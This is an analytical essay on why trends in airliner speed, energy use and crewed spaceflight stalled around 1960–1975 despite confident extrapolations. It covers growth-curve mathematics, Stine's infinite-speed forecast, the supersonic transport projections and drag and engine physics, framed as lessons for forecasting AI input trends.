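# The stalls in aircraft speed, energy use and crewed spaceflight, the forecasts they defeated, and what they imply for AI trends

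## Growth curves, plateaus and the kinds of limit that end a trend

For much of the twentieth century, aircraft flew faster every decade, people in industrial countries used more energy, and from 1961 crewed spacecraft went farther from Earth. Forecasters extended these trends and predicted supersonic airliners, doubled energy use and people on Mars in the 1980s. Instead, each trend reached a plateau, a long period in which a measure that had been rising stays flat or falls slightly. The cruising speed of airliners (the speed they hold for most of a flight) stopped rising around 1960. Crewed spaceflight stalled after the Moon landings of 1969–1972, and energy use per person in the United States stopped growing between 1973 and 1979. "After 1970" is therefore only a rough label for the three stalls.

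### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Most of these forecasts relied on trend extrapolation, which means finding the curve that best fits past data and extending it forward. Hetman explains in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey that NATO's aerospace research group published in 1977, that the technique assumes whatever drove the series will go on driving it with little change. Hetman thought this assumption highly controversial beyond a certain horizon, and noted that some people called the technique "naive", although it was the most widely used one.

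A great deal depends on the choice of function. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the yearly addition itself keeps getting larger:

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + r)^t

N₀ is the starting amount, r the yearly growth rate as a fraction, and t the number of years. A quantity that grows this way always takes the same time to double, however large it already is:

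doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate

A quantity that grows 7 percent a year doubles about every ten years and is almost thirty times as large after fifty. If it grew linearly instead, adding the first year's increase every year, it would be four and a half times as large.

On ordinary graph paper an exponential series bends upward ever more steeply, and the eye has trouble judging where it will go next. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios: the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much height as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the growth formula gives

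log N(t) = log N₀ + t × log(1 + r)

which is the equation of a straight line. Anyone with a ruler can extend a straight line, and the extension looks no bolder than the data, just one more inch on a line that has already run for five. That inch may stand for a factor of ten.

### S-curves and envelope curves

Forecasters of the period knew that no physical quantity grows exponentially for ever. Their usual correction was the S-curve, or logistic curve, on which growth starts out nearly exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the formula:

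Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Q is the quantity at time t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint (where Q is half of L), and k is the initial growth rate. The growth rate later is k × (1 − Q/L). A quantity therefore grows at 99 percent of its initial rate when it is at 1 percent of its ceiling, at 50 percent of that initial rate when it is at 50 percent of its ceiling, and at 10 percent when it is at 90 percent.

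An S-curve takes a long time to separate visibly from an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 under a ceiling of 100. When exponential growth would have reached 10, the S-curve is at about 9.2. When exponential growth would have reached 100, the S-curve is at about 50, and two doublings later the figures are 400 and about 80. On a logarithmic chart covering four powers of ten, the gap between 9.2 and 10 is less than a hundredth of the chart's height, which is smaller than the scatter in most historical data.

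An S-curve also describes a pattern without explaining it. Hetman objected to the biological comparisons that had grown up around the method because they implied that each technology grows according to some inner law of its own. Wagenvoort compiled 120 histories of growth, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and found that the real curves are typically lopsided, with the fastest growth somewhat before the halfway mark. Those histories mostly concern the spread of a technology, which has a clear ceiling because eventually everyone who wants a telephone, for example, has one.

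For a measure of performance such as speed, the forecaster has to find the ceiling elsewhere. One chart in Hetman's survey plots the speed of US combat aircraft with an exponential and an S-curve through the data. The S-curve's ceiling is orbital velocity, 17,400 miles per hour, given as the "natural limit". With a ceiling that high, the S-curve forecast was hardly more cautious than the exponential one. At 1,740 miles per hour, well over twice the speed of sound, the S-curve's growth rate would still have been nine-tenths of its original value. Ceilings estimated from early data, by contrast, tend to be too low.

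A single S-curve leaves out replacement. Propeller aircraft approached their ceiling, jets took over, and the speed of aircraft in general kept rising. The envelope curve allows for this. It is the line over a succession of S-curves, each belonging to a new technology that takes over as the last one levels off. In symbols it lies close to

E(t) = the largest of Q₁(t), Q₂(t), Q₃(t), …

where each Q is the S-curve of one technology. If the successors arrive at even intervals, and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before, the envelope grows exponentially even though every curve beneath it flattens. Hetman observed that in many published examples the envelope did plot as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He also expected it to bend into an S-curve of its own in the long run, and he remarked drily that the literature had been repeating the same examples for a decade.

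One of those examples was speed. Hetman's version of the chart starts in 1750 and passes through express trains, cars, propeller aircraft, jets, missiles and chemical rockets, then continues to a nuclear rocket and an interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis that ends in 2000. No nuclear rocket had flown when he wrote. Supporters of the method considered it a strength that an envelope lets the forecaster predict a capability without knowing which technology will supply it. But the line keeps rising only if a successor appears, and the fact that successors appeared regularly in the past is weak evidence that another will.

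Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains why. In his account, progress comes in bursts between barriers, and a breakthrough often has to wait for a supporting technology from another field. Aircraft needed light engines, and later cheap aluminium, which in turn needed cheap electricity. Nuclear fusion is his example of a successor that failed to arrive. The hydrogen bomb had followed the fission bomb so quickly that most scientists at first expected a fusion power station to be not much harder to build than a fission one. Then they encountered a previously unknown class of instabilities in hot plasma, and the expected date kept moving further away. But a slowdown is not enough to show that a technology has reached its limit. Ayres also cited computer chess, where progress had slowed and, he wrote, nobody was any longer predicting when machines would overtake the best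 human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion ten years later.

### Records, typical service and totals

Two people can agree on a growth curve but use it to forecast different things, such as a record, typical service or a total. A record is the best performance anyone has achieved, such as the speed of the fastest aircraft ever flown. Typical service is what an ordinary customer gets, such as a scheduled airliner's cruising speed. A total adds up everyone's use, as national energy consumption does.

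The three can part company for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, a case study by a group that examines past technologies for their bearing on AI forecasts, follows the official speed record for crewed aircraft from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, broke it in 1956 by a margin worth nineteen years of progress at the old pace. From then until 1965 it rose by 129 miles per hour each year. So the record was climbing at about eight times its earlier pace in the very years when airliner cruising speed stopped rising. A forecaster in 1960 who looked only at records would have seen a trend in excellent health. (The group treats the series as linear within each period, incidentally, and a steady 16 miles per hour a year is a shrinking percentage of a growing speed. Drawn on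 a logarithmic scale, the first half-century of records bends over.)

A speed record needs only one aircraft and one successful flight, while a commercial service needs a fleet, airports that can handle it, acceptable maintenance bills and enough passengers at the fare. Hetman reproduces a scale of seven levels to which a forecast may refer, including a full-scale prototype (the third), first commercial use (the fourth) and wide adoption (the fifth). He blamed much of the confusion about technology on people who mixed these levels without noticing. Yet trend correlation, a technique in the same survey, depends on moving between them. Its standard illustration plots the speed of combat aircraft above that of transport aircraft and forecasts the second from the first with a time lag. Hetman worried that the lag is hard to measure. A larger difficulty is that the method works only if airlines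 eventually buy aircraft as fast as those air forces bought earlier. Air forces will pay a great deal to outrun an enemy, but passengers have no comparable reason to fly at twice the speed of sound.

A total can keep growing when use per person does not. If energy use per person is flat and the population grows by one percent a year, national energy use still doubles in about seventy years. Hetman's survey similarly breaks down US airlines' passenger-miles into the miles their planes fly, the average number of seats and the share of seats filled. Speed is not one of these factors, so airlines could multiply their traffic, and did, with aircraft no faster than those of 1960.

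### Four kinds of limit

A physical limit is a law of nature or a property of materials that makes further growth impossible or much more expensive. For example, water boiling in an open pan at sea level stays at 100 degrees Celsius however high the flame is.

An economic limit is the point at which the next increase costs more than buyers or funders will pay. The first layer of insulation in a loft may pay for itself within a few winters. A fourth layer would save so little heat that few householders buy one.

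A trend reaches a demand-side limit when users want little more of something, even at a price they can afford. Few families with a working refrigerator would buy another at half price. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. In Ayres's description of how industries age, elasticity is high when a product is new and falls as the market fills up.

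A political limit is a law, budget or decision that stops growth that would otherwise be possible. For example, most cars can go much faster than the speed limit on the road they are using.

Real cases rarely fit just one kind of limit, because a physical effect usually stops a trend by raising its cost. The "sound barrier" is an example. Engineers had once assumed that aircraft speed would rise more or less smoothly with engine power. But near the speed of sound, as Ayres explains, turbulence increases sharply, and the power an aircraft needs climbs much faster than its speed. Supersonic flight is still possible, and military pilots had been doing it since 1947, but for an airline the extra power means higher fuel costs. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its slower rivals. Ayres wrote in 1987 that it ran at a loss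 despite premium fares and heavy government subsidy for building the planes. The subsidy shows that political decisions can also prolong a trend, since governments funded the technology beyond the point where its customers would have paid for it.

Costs can climb in this way long before anyone reaches an absolute barrier. Ayres's best data come from oil refining, where engineers spent decades getting more and better petrol out of each barrel. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its three main successors cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million. Each improved performance over the process before it by 22 to 35 percent, and after 1942 the improvement stopped. This is one industry, and Ayres admitted that such figures are scarce. Rising development costs end a trend only when they exceed the benefit, and a 25 percent gain is worth far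 more to a large industry than to a small one.

The benefit can also change abruptly. Making steel in bulk requires a furnace hotter than about 1,540 degrees Celsius. Ayres points out that going from 1,300 to 1,350 degrees was of little use, going from 1,500 to 1,550 opened up a new industry, and the next 50 degrees mattered much less. A technology can stall well below its physical limit because the next improvement would not let anyone do anything new.

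One way to tell the kinds of limit apart is to ask what would have restarted growth. If a cheaper engine would have been enough, the limit was economic, though it may have had a physical cause. If a vote in a legislature would have been enough, the limit was political. If neither a lower price nor a new law would have made much difference, users already had as much as they wanted. The test is less clear for a government programme such as crewed spaceflight, because the legislature is also the customer.

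AI developers depend on rapidly growing inputs: computing power, chips, electricity, data, researchers' work and money. Do any of these trends face physical, economic, demand-side or political limits like those that stopped the earlier trends, and if so, how close are those limits?

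## The speed curves drawn between 1953 and the late 1960s

### The Air Force curve of 1953

In 1953 members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time and extended the curve. According to Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, they predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe reached escape velocity fifteen months later. If Stine's account is accurate, the forecast was very good.

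The account seems to rest on G. Harry Stine's word alone. Stine, a rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, told the story in 1961, after the events. An editor's preface to his essay describes him as a close associate of William O. Davis, a former chief of the research office, so he was well placed to know what had happened there, but also to hear a flattering version. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a technology-blog essay, gives the same account but takes it from Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, which also discusses Stine's essay. The preface gives a small reason to doubt the story. After Sputnik, Stine guessed that the first person would reach orbit in 1967, six years too late. That is an odd guess for someone who knew of a curve that had just given the right year for the first satellite, though he may have learned of the curve later.

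The officers cannot have drawn their curve by extending a plain exponential through aircraft speeds. The Technium gives 60 kilometres per hour for the Wright brothers in 1905 and 1,215 for the record at the end of 1953, a growth rate of about 6.5 percent a year. At that rate an aircraft would have reached orbital velocity around 2003. Stine's figures are higher because they include experimental rocket planes, but an exponential through them still gives about 1985. To get 1957, the officers must have drawn a curve that steepened even on a logarithmic scale, or included unmanned rockets, which were already far faster than any aircraft.

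The Technium's essay exaggerates when it describes the curve as the only thing in 1953 that pointed to space flight, at a time when none of the technology existed. American engineers had produced a preliminary design in 1946 for a satellite launcher intended to reach 17,000 miles per hour. In 1948 a panel of civilian scientists told the Defense Department that a satellite was feasible but that nobody had yet shown a use for one that would justify the cost. The Air Force lacked a reason to hurry, and by Stine's account the officers drew the curve to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should get moving.

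### Stine's essay of 1961

Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, dates Stine's "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" to May 1961. Stine's job at a research company was to spot new fields early, and he wrote that trend curves were useful for selling a "screwball concept" to management. He complained that his fellow science-fiction writers, supposedly the wildest forecasters, kept predicting too little.

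Stine's example was speed. In 30,000 BC a person could walk at 4 miles per hour and run at about 10. By 2000 BC a rider on a horse could reach 30. Ships reached 40 by 1800 (a very generous figure for a sailing ship), and trains went from 10 miles per hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. The aeroplane started at 30 miles per hour in 1903 and reached 200 in the 1920s, 500 in the late 1930s, Mach 1 (the speed of sound) in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952, though the first Mach 2 flight actually took place in November 1953. The rocket came next, and Stine expected a crew to reach orbital velocity during 1961.

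He noticed that the speed of each device rose steeply and then levelled off at a practical limit, and that each big jump came from a device built on a new principle. He was describing the envelope curve in everyday language. He thought aeroplane speeds were already levelling off at around Mach 2, but he saw no levelling in the combined curve, because the rocket had arrived in time to continue it.

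Stine then tried to straighten the combined curve by plotting it on different scales. On ordinary scales, it looked almost flat until recent years and then shot upward. It still bent upward when he used a logarithmic scale for speed, and even when he also used a reversed logarithmic scale for time.

He concluded from this that forecasters expect progress to be too slow. In his view, laypeople imagine that progress will stop at today's level, scientists extend it at a constant slope, and science-fiction writers use a straight exponential, which had led them to expect space flight around 1975 and a Moon landing around 2000. He argued that the correct curve was steeper than any of these and that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", or possibly sooner.

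Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would do it, but he reasoned that if the curve was right, a major scientific breakthrough must be coming, probably within a few years. He suggested that it might be a new space drive or an anti-gravity machine. He also expected computers, better management and accumulated knowledge to shorten the time from theory to working hardware. These are reasons to expect faster engineering once somebody has found a new principle of propulsion, but they do little to show that such a principle exists.

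### How a curve reaches infinity on a given date

An exponential never reaches infinity, however long it runs. The simplest curve that does so at a finite date is a hyperbola:

v(t) = C / (T − t)

Here v is speed, t is the year, T is the year in which speed becomes infinite, and C is a constant. As t approaches T the denominator shrinks towards zero and v grows without limit. The growth rate explains the difference from an exponential:

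(dv/dt) / v = 1 / (T − t) = v / C

This rate is constant in exponential growth, but in hyperbolic growth it rises in proportion to v, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If T is 80 years away, the first doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, then 10, and so on. These infinitely many intervals add up to 80 years.

If speed follows a hyperbola that ends in 1982, then speed multiplied by the years left until 1982 must always equal C. The table tests this against Stine's data, using 1938 for "the late 1930s", 660 miles per hour for Mach 1 at high altitude and 17,400 miles per hour for orbital velocity.

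| Date | Fastest example | Miles per hour | Years until 1982 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | runner | 10 | 31,981 | 320,000 |
| 2000 BC | horse | 30 | 3,981 | 119,000 |
| 1800 | ship | 40 | 182 | 7,300 |
| 1903 | aeroplane | 30 | 79 | 2,400 |
| 1905 | train | 128 | 77 | 9,900 |
| 1938 | aeroplane | 500 | 44 | 22,000 |
| 1947 | aeroplane | 660 | 35 | 23,000 |
| 1952 | aeroplane | 1,320 | 30 | 40,000 |
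| 1961 | crewed spacecraft | 17,400 | 21 | 365,000 |

The product is nowhere near constant. It falls for thirty thousand years, because early speeds grew much more slowly than a hyperbola, and between 1903 and 1961 it rises about 150-fold, because speeds in that period grew much faster than one. A steeper family of curves can accommodate the modern points:

v(t) = C / (T − t)^n

With n = 1 this is the simple hyperbola. The curve passes through the speeds of the 1903 aeroplane and the 1961 orbital flight and reaches infinity in 1982 only if n is about 4.8.

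But the data don't determine that number. A simple hyperbola through the same two points reaches infinity little more than a month after the orbital flight. With n = 10 the date is 2026. An exponential through them never reaches infinity and gives about 174,000 miles per hour for 1982. Two forecasters who agreed on both speeds could therefore have disagreed by any amount about the date of infinite speed, because they chose different formulas. Stine's special graph paper didn't help, because its reversed logarithmic time scale has to count backwards from some date, and a hyperbola looks straight on it only if that date is T.

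The steeper curve can also be read as an envelope in which each new technology is ten times as fast as the one before, but the intervals between them shrink by a constant factor instead of staying even. Because the intervals add up to a finite time, the envelope reaches infinite speed on a finite date. To match Stine's date, each interval has to be about 62 percent as long as the previous one. Starting from 30 miles per hour in 1903, the curve requires 300 in 1933, 3,000 in 1952, 30,000 in 1963 and 300,000 in 1970, and it passes the speed of light in 1979. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 miles per hour in May 1969.

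### Horses, trains and rockets in one series

Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, a mailing-list post that reproduces part of his book, dismisses Stine's graphs as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". In the table, the product hardly changed between 1938 and 1947, when the series contained only aeroplanes. It rose ninefold between 1952 and 1961, almost entirely because Stine switched from aeroplanes to rockets. He mistook the steep rise from that switch for a general trend in speed and projected it forward.

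But the switch from aeroplanes to spacecraft was a special case. An aeroplane can fly usefully at any speed that keeps it in the air, so its speed can increase in small steps. A satellite in low orbit has to travel at roughly 17,400 miles per hour, because at a much lower speed it falls back to Earth. The series therefore had to jump by a factor of thirteen as soon as someone launched a crew into orbit. Escape velocity is only about 1.4 times orbital velocity, and a crew that reaches it needs no more speed to get to the Moon or the nearer planets. Going faster would shorten the trip, but whether to do so depends on the cost and how long people are willing to wait.

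The points also represent different kinds of achievement. Many people could gallop at 30 miles per hour, the 128 miles per hour of 1905 was one railway's claim for one train, and the orbital flight took the resources of a superpower. Stine starts the modern series with the aeroplane of 1903, which was slower than the trains of its day and so does not belong on a curve of top speeds. If the series starts with the train of 1905 instead, the n that leads to 1982 drops from 4.8 to 3.8.

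Stine applied the same reasoning to other series, including life expectancy, population and the number of circuits in computers, and asserted that all of them would go vertical before 2000. The energy curve produced the most extreme result. Stine compared the serfs and slaves of a feudal baron with the engine of a modern car and concluded that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the entire sun generates. The sun's output is more than 10²¹ times that of a 200-horsepower engine, a difference of about 71 doublings. Reaching it in twenty years would require energy per person to double every three and a half months. Stine noted that anyone who uses energy has to get rid of it somewhere, which is a reason to doubt the forecast, but he presented this as an interesting question for writers.

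Physics should also have ruled out the speed forecast, because no material object can travel faster than light. Broderick jokes that the curve must reflect a confusion of Newton's physics with Einstein's. When Broderick (1996) asked Stine about these predictions, Stine replied that science fiction was *still* too conservative.

### Why the curve worked once

The experts of the 1950s did worse than the curve, so it would be unfair to judge the method only by 1982. Even after Sputnik, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin did so in April 1961. The experts seem to have given too much weight to the engineering problems they knew in detail. A curve through past speeds leaves out such problems, which in this case was an advantage.

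The forecast of orbital velocity in 1957 was correct only if uncrewed vehicles are included. Stine noted that the curves for crewed and uncrewed vehicles separated at about this point, and crewed vehicles reached orbital velocity four years later than forecast. This was also a single prediction, and people retell it because it came true.

The two forecasts differed mainly in whether a successor technology existed. By 1953 rockets worked. German engineers had fired thousands of V-2 missiles during the war, and both superpowers wanted missiles with a longer range. A missile that can cross an ocean needs most of the speed of a satellite, so the officers were extending a trend that engineers already knew how to continue and that governments had a military reason to fund. In 1961 Stine had no machine that could continue the curve, and he inferred from the curve that there would be one.

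Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), written by a committee of US engineers and scientists for the National Materials Advisory Board, cites a late-1940s study in which Theodore von Kármán's group described the technical opportunities open to the Army Air Forces. The Air Force believed the forecast and funded the research it called for, which the committee thought made success more likely and brought it closer. A curve of military speeds therefore partly reflects what an air force was willing to buy, and it can continue only as long as the air force keeps buying. This cannot explain why the forecast for 1957 was correct, since the satellite was Soviet, but it is a good reason to be wary of treating the trend as a law of technology.

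### More cautious methods

Ralph Lenz, an engineer at the Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division in Ohio, used aircraft speeds for a more modest purpose. In *Technological Forecasting*, a report that Smelt (1969), in *The Second Century Papers*, a Lockheed engineer's look at the future of aeronautics, lists in its second edition of 1962, Lenz applied trend correlation, with military aircraft as the precursor of transport aircraft:

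transport speed in year t = military speed in year t − L

where L is the lag. For the next L years such a forecast depends only on speeds that pilots have already flown, so it cannot run off to infinity. To look further ahead, the forecaster has to extrapolate the military trend as well, and the old difficulties return.

For example, Germany's Messerschmitt 262 jet fighter entered service in 1944 with a top speed of about 540 miles per hour, and the Boeing 707 brought similar speeds to airline passengers fourteen years later, in 1958. The US Air Force received its first Mach 2 fighter, the F-104, that same year, so the same lag would have put a Mach 2 airliner in service in about 1972. Concorde carried its first paying passengers in 1976, which would have made this a quite good forecast of first commercial use, but it would have been useless for predicting what most airlines would fly.

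The envelope curves that Robert Ayres championed in the 1960s covered longer periods and did not use a precursor. In *Turning Point*, Ayres (2006) refers back to his defence of the method and argues that, because an economy has a great deal of inertia, the future is more likely to continue past trends than to depart from them. Inertia supports a steady growth rate, but not one that keeps rising, as Stine's did. A steady rate can also be far too high. A plain exponential through Stine's points for 1903 and 1961 gives 174,000 miles per hour for 1982, seven times the speed of Apollo 10.

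Other forecasters returned to asking experts and looked for better ways to question them. In October 1967 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped to organise a symposium on the subject. Its proceedings, Martino and Oberbeck's *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (1967), open with a paper on the Delphi method by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In Delphi, panel members give anonymous estimates, see the spread of answers and are asked to revise their own. Dalkey reported that on questions with a known answer, such as almanac facts, the median usually moved towards the truth. On long-range technological forecasts he could report only that opinions converged, and a panel can converge on a wrong date.

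By 1971 the National Materials Advisory Board's committee, for which Lenz served as a liaison representative, was warning against the "mindless extension of exponential trends". It pointed out that if US spending on research and development had kept growing as it did in the mid-1960s, it would have overtaken the gross national product well before 2000. The committee preferred growth curves with a ceiling, as long as the ceiling was real. Early investigators had wrongly taken the speed of sound as the upper limit for aircraft. The committee also recommended forecasting several related measures together and checking that the results were physically consistent with one another.

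The committee's most useful remark was about which quantity to plot. It observed that, on the trend in speed, the new generation of large airliners "should all be Mach 2 aircraft". They were not, because the airlines that bought them cared mainly about the cost of carrying a ton for a mile. The new aircraft did fit the trend in ton-miles per hour, which a manufacturer can raise by building a bigger aeroplane that flies no faster. The committee had the benefit of hindsight, since the first Boeing 747s were already in service when it reported. A forecaster in 1960 would have seen both curves rising, and would have had to ask the airlines what they wanted to pay for to pick the right one.

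## Airliner cruising speed since 1958

In October 1958 Pan American began flying the Boeing 707 between New York and Paris. The 707's specified cruising speed was 525 knots (604 miles per hour). In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, a 2009 answer to a reader, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela puts the cruising speed of current airliners at about 480 to 510 knots. Newer long-haul jets such as the Boeing 787 also cruise within that range.

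| Airliner | First service | Cruising speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 (propeller) | 1936 | about 180 |
| Douglas DC-6 (propeller) | 1947 | about 270 |
| Douglas DC-7C (propeller) | 1956 | about 300 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 525 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | about 505 |
| Concorde | 1976 | about 1,160 |
| Current airliners | – | 480–510 |

From the DC-3 to the 707, cruising speed grew by about 4.9 percent a year. Another 22 years of growth at that rate would have brought it to 1,530 knots, or Mach 2.7, in 1980. Boeing chose the same speed for its supersonic airliner. But more than half of the increase had come all at once, with the switch from propellers to jets, and Concorde was the only airliner faster than the 707 to carry many passengers.

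The speed record kept rising for a few more years. In May 1965 a Lockheed YF-12, a prototype interceptor, reached 2,070 miles per hour, and in July 1976 the closely related SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since. The record rose by an average of about 11 miles per hour a year between 1965 and 1976, compared with the 129 AI Impacts found for the preceding nine years.

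Air forces had lost much of their interest in large, fast aircraft because a missile could deliver a bomb sooner. This affected airlines, which had always borrowed heavily from the military. DoD-NASA-DOT's *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (1972), a joint study by three US government bodies, lists 51 major advances in American aviation since 1925 and credits the military with sponsoring about 70 percent of them. On average, an advance reached civil aircraft about five years after its first demonstration. The study traces the first jet airliners to military work on swept-wing jets, and reports that cutbacks in large military aircraft since the mid-1950s had already reduced the flow of hardware to civil builders. Anyone who predicted airliner speeds from bomber speeds was therefore relying on new bombers at a time when fewer were being developed.

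### The supersonic fleet that forecasters expected

Airlines in 1960 had good reason to expect another jump in speed. Jets were faster than propeller airliners and also cheaper to run per seat, because their engines needed less maintenance and each aircraft could make more trips in a day. As long as faster aircraft were also cheaper to run, nobody had to work out whether airlines were buying them for their speed or their lower costs.

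Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport, or SST, the following June, and at the end of 1966 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose Boeing's design, the 2707, to carry around 300 passengers. In 1967 the FAA forecast a market for about 500 American SSTs by 1990 if they could fly supersonically only over water, and for more than twice as many without that restriction. By late 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 delivery positions, but Boeing never completed a prototype.

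Concorde's backers had expected to sell about 350 aircraft. When the first prototype flew in March 1969, sixteen airlines held options on 74. These options cost the airlines little and did not oblige them to buy, and Pan American and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973. The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and development aircraft, and only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France.

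The same forecasts shaped the Boeing 747. Boeing and Pan American expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-haul passenger traffic, leaving the 747 to carry freight. Boeing's engineers therefore put the cockpit above the main deck, creating the aircraft's hump, so that a freighter's nose could swing open. Early forecasts put sales at about 400. Boeing built 1,574, most of them for passengers, and delivered the last, a freighter, in January 2023. By then airlines were replacing passenger 747s with twin-engined jets that flew no faster.

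Forecasters again projected demand for faster airliners more than a decade after Concorde entered service. The National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992), drawing on a 1989 Boeing study, describes a potential world market for 600 to 1,500 high-speed airliners that might enter service around 2005. The council called the projections optimistic and said they depended on fares only 10 to 20 percent above ordinary ones. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, ended its research programme on such aircraft in 1999, and nobody built one.

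The council's air traffic forecast was much more accurate. The council expected the world's airlines to fly three trillion passenger-miles in 2010, about what they flew, and by 2019 the total had passed five trillion. Demand for travel grew as much as the forecasters needed, but passengers flew on subsonic jets.

### Drag and the speed of sound

An aircraft in level flight needs lift equal to its weight and thrust equal to its drag, the force of the air resisting its motion. Engineers write drag as

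D = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C_D

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area, and C_D a coefficient that depends on the aircraft's shape, its angle to the air and its Mach number. The v² seems to settle the question: at twice the speed an aircraft should meet four times the drag. But lift grows with ρ × v² as well, so a faster aircraft can climb to where the air is thinner and still hold itself up. Concorde cruised at up to 60,000 feet, in air less than half as dense as a 747 flies through.

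The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is therefore a better guide to the cost of speed. Since lift equals weight,

D = weight ÷ (L/D)

A 100-tonne aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) of 17 needs about 6 tonnes of thrust. With an L/D of 7, it needs about 14 tonnes. The energy it uses is thrust times distance, so an aircraft that flew faster at the same L/D would need no more energy per kilometre.

Near the speed of sound, L/D falls sharply. A moving aircraft pushes on the air ahead of it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound, so at low speeds the air begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. As the aircraft approaches Mach 1, it catches up with its own disturbances, which merge into shock waves. A shock wave abruptly compresses and heats the air, and the engines have to supply that energy. The extra resistance is called wave drag.

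Wave drag starts below Mach 1 because air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing. At a flight speed of around Mach 0.85, some of that air is already supersonic and forms shock waves. At slightly higher speeds the shock waves strengthen, and the drag coefficient can double or more before the aircraft reaches the speed of sound.

Swept-back wings delay the rise. To a first approximation, a wing responds only to the part of the airflow that crosses its leading edge at a right angle:

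effective Mach number = M × cos(sweep angle)

At Mach 0.85, the 707's wing sweep of 35 degrees reduces the effective Mach number to 0.70. But a swept wing has to be larger and heavier than a straight one to do the same job. According to the MIT School of Engineering, a builder who accepts a slightly lower speed can use less sweep and make a smaller, lighter and cheaper aircraft. The Boeing 777's wing is swept 31.6 degrees.

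Beyond Mach 1 the aircraft never gets free of wave drag. A rule of thumb by the aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann, who worked on Concorde's wing, puts the best L/D a designer can hope for at

maximum L/D ≈ 4 × (M + 3) ÷ M

The estimated maximum lift-to-drag ratio is 10 at Mach 2 and 8 at Mach 3. Concorde achieved about 7 in cruise, while a 747 achieves about 17. Better design could have closed only part of this gap.

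Engines gave airlines a second reason to stay at the 707's speed. A jet engine takes in air at the aircraft's speed v and throws it out at a higher speed v_j. Thrust and propulsive efficiency (the share of the jet's power that actually pushes the aircraft along) are

thrust = mass of air per second × (v_j − v)

efficiency = 2 ÷ (1 + v_j ÷ v)

An engine can thus produce the same thrust with less wasted energy by accelerating a larger amount of air to a lower speed. At 250 metres per second, roughly an airliner's cruising speed, an exhaust at 500 metres per second gives an efficiency of 67 percent. An exhaust at 350 metres per second gives 83 percent, although the engine must then move two and a half times as much air. High-bypass engines move the extra air with a large front fan that sends most of it around the turbine instead of through it, up to 93 percent in the newest designs that Drela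 described. Their intakes are nearly ten feet across, more than twice as wide as the older ones.

The same engine would be useless on Concorde. At Mach 2, air enters the intake at about 600 metres per second, so an exhaust at 350 metres per second would slow the aircraft down. A wide fan also causes a lot of drag at supersonic speed. The main advance in airliner engines after 1960 therefore worked only at the speeds airliners already flew, and each improvement to the fan put supersonic aircraft further behind subsonic ones.

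### Concorde and the 747 over the Atlantic

The Breguet range equation combines the engine, the aerodynamics and the weight. If c is the weight of fuel an engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust, an aircraft of weight W burns c × W ÷ (L/D) every hour. As it burns fuel it gets lighter and needs less thrust. Adding this up over the flight gives

R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁ ÷ W₂)

where R is the distance, V the speed, W₁ the weight at the start and W₂ the weight at the end. Solved for the fuel, it becomes

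fuel = W₂ × (e^(R ÷ [(V/c) × (L/D)]) − 1)

The table applies this to a flight of 5,550 kilometres, about the distance from London to New York. The speeds, fuel consumption rates and lift-to-drag ratios are commonly published values for Concorde and for the 747-400, a version that entered service in 1989. The landing weights are estimates that add together the weight of the empty aircraft, 100 kilograms per passenger and a fuel reserve of 11 to 13 tonnes.

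| | Concorde | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| V, km per hour | 2,150 | 900 |
| c, per hour | 1.195 | 0.605 |
| V/c, km | 1,799 | 1,488 |
| L/D | 7.1 | 17 |
| Seats | 100 | 416 |
| W₂, tonnes | 100 | 235 |
| Fuel, tonnes | 54 | 58 |
| Fuel per seat-kilometre, grams | 98 | 25 |

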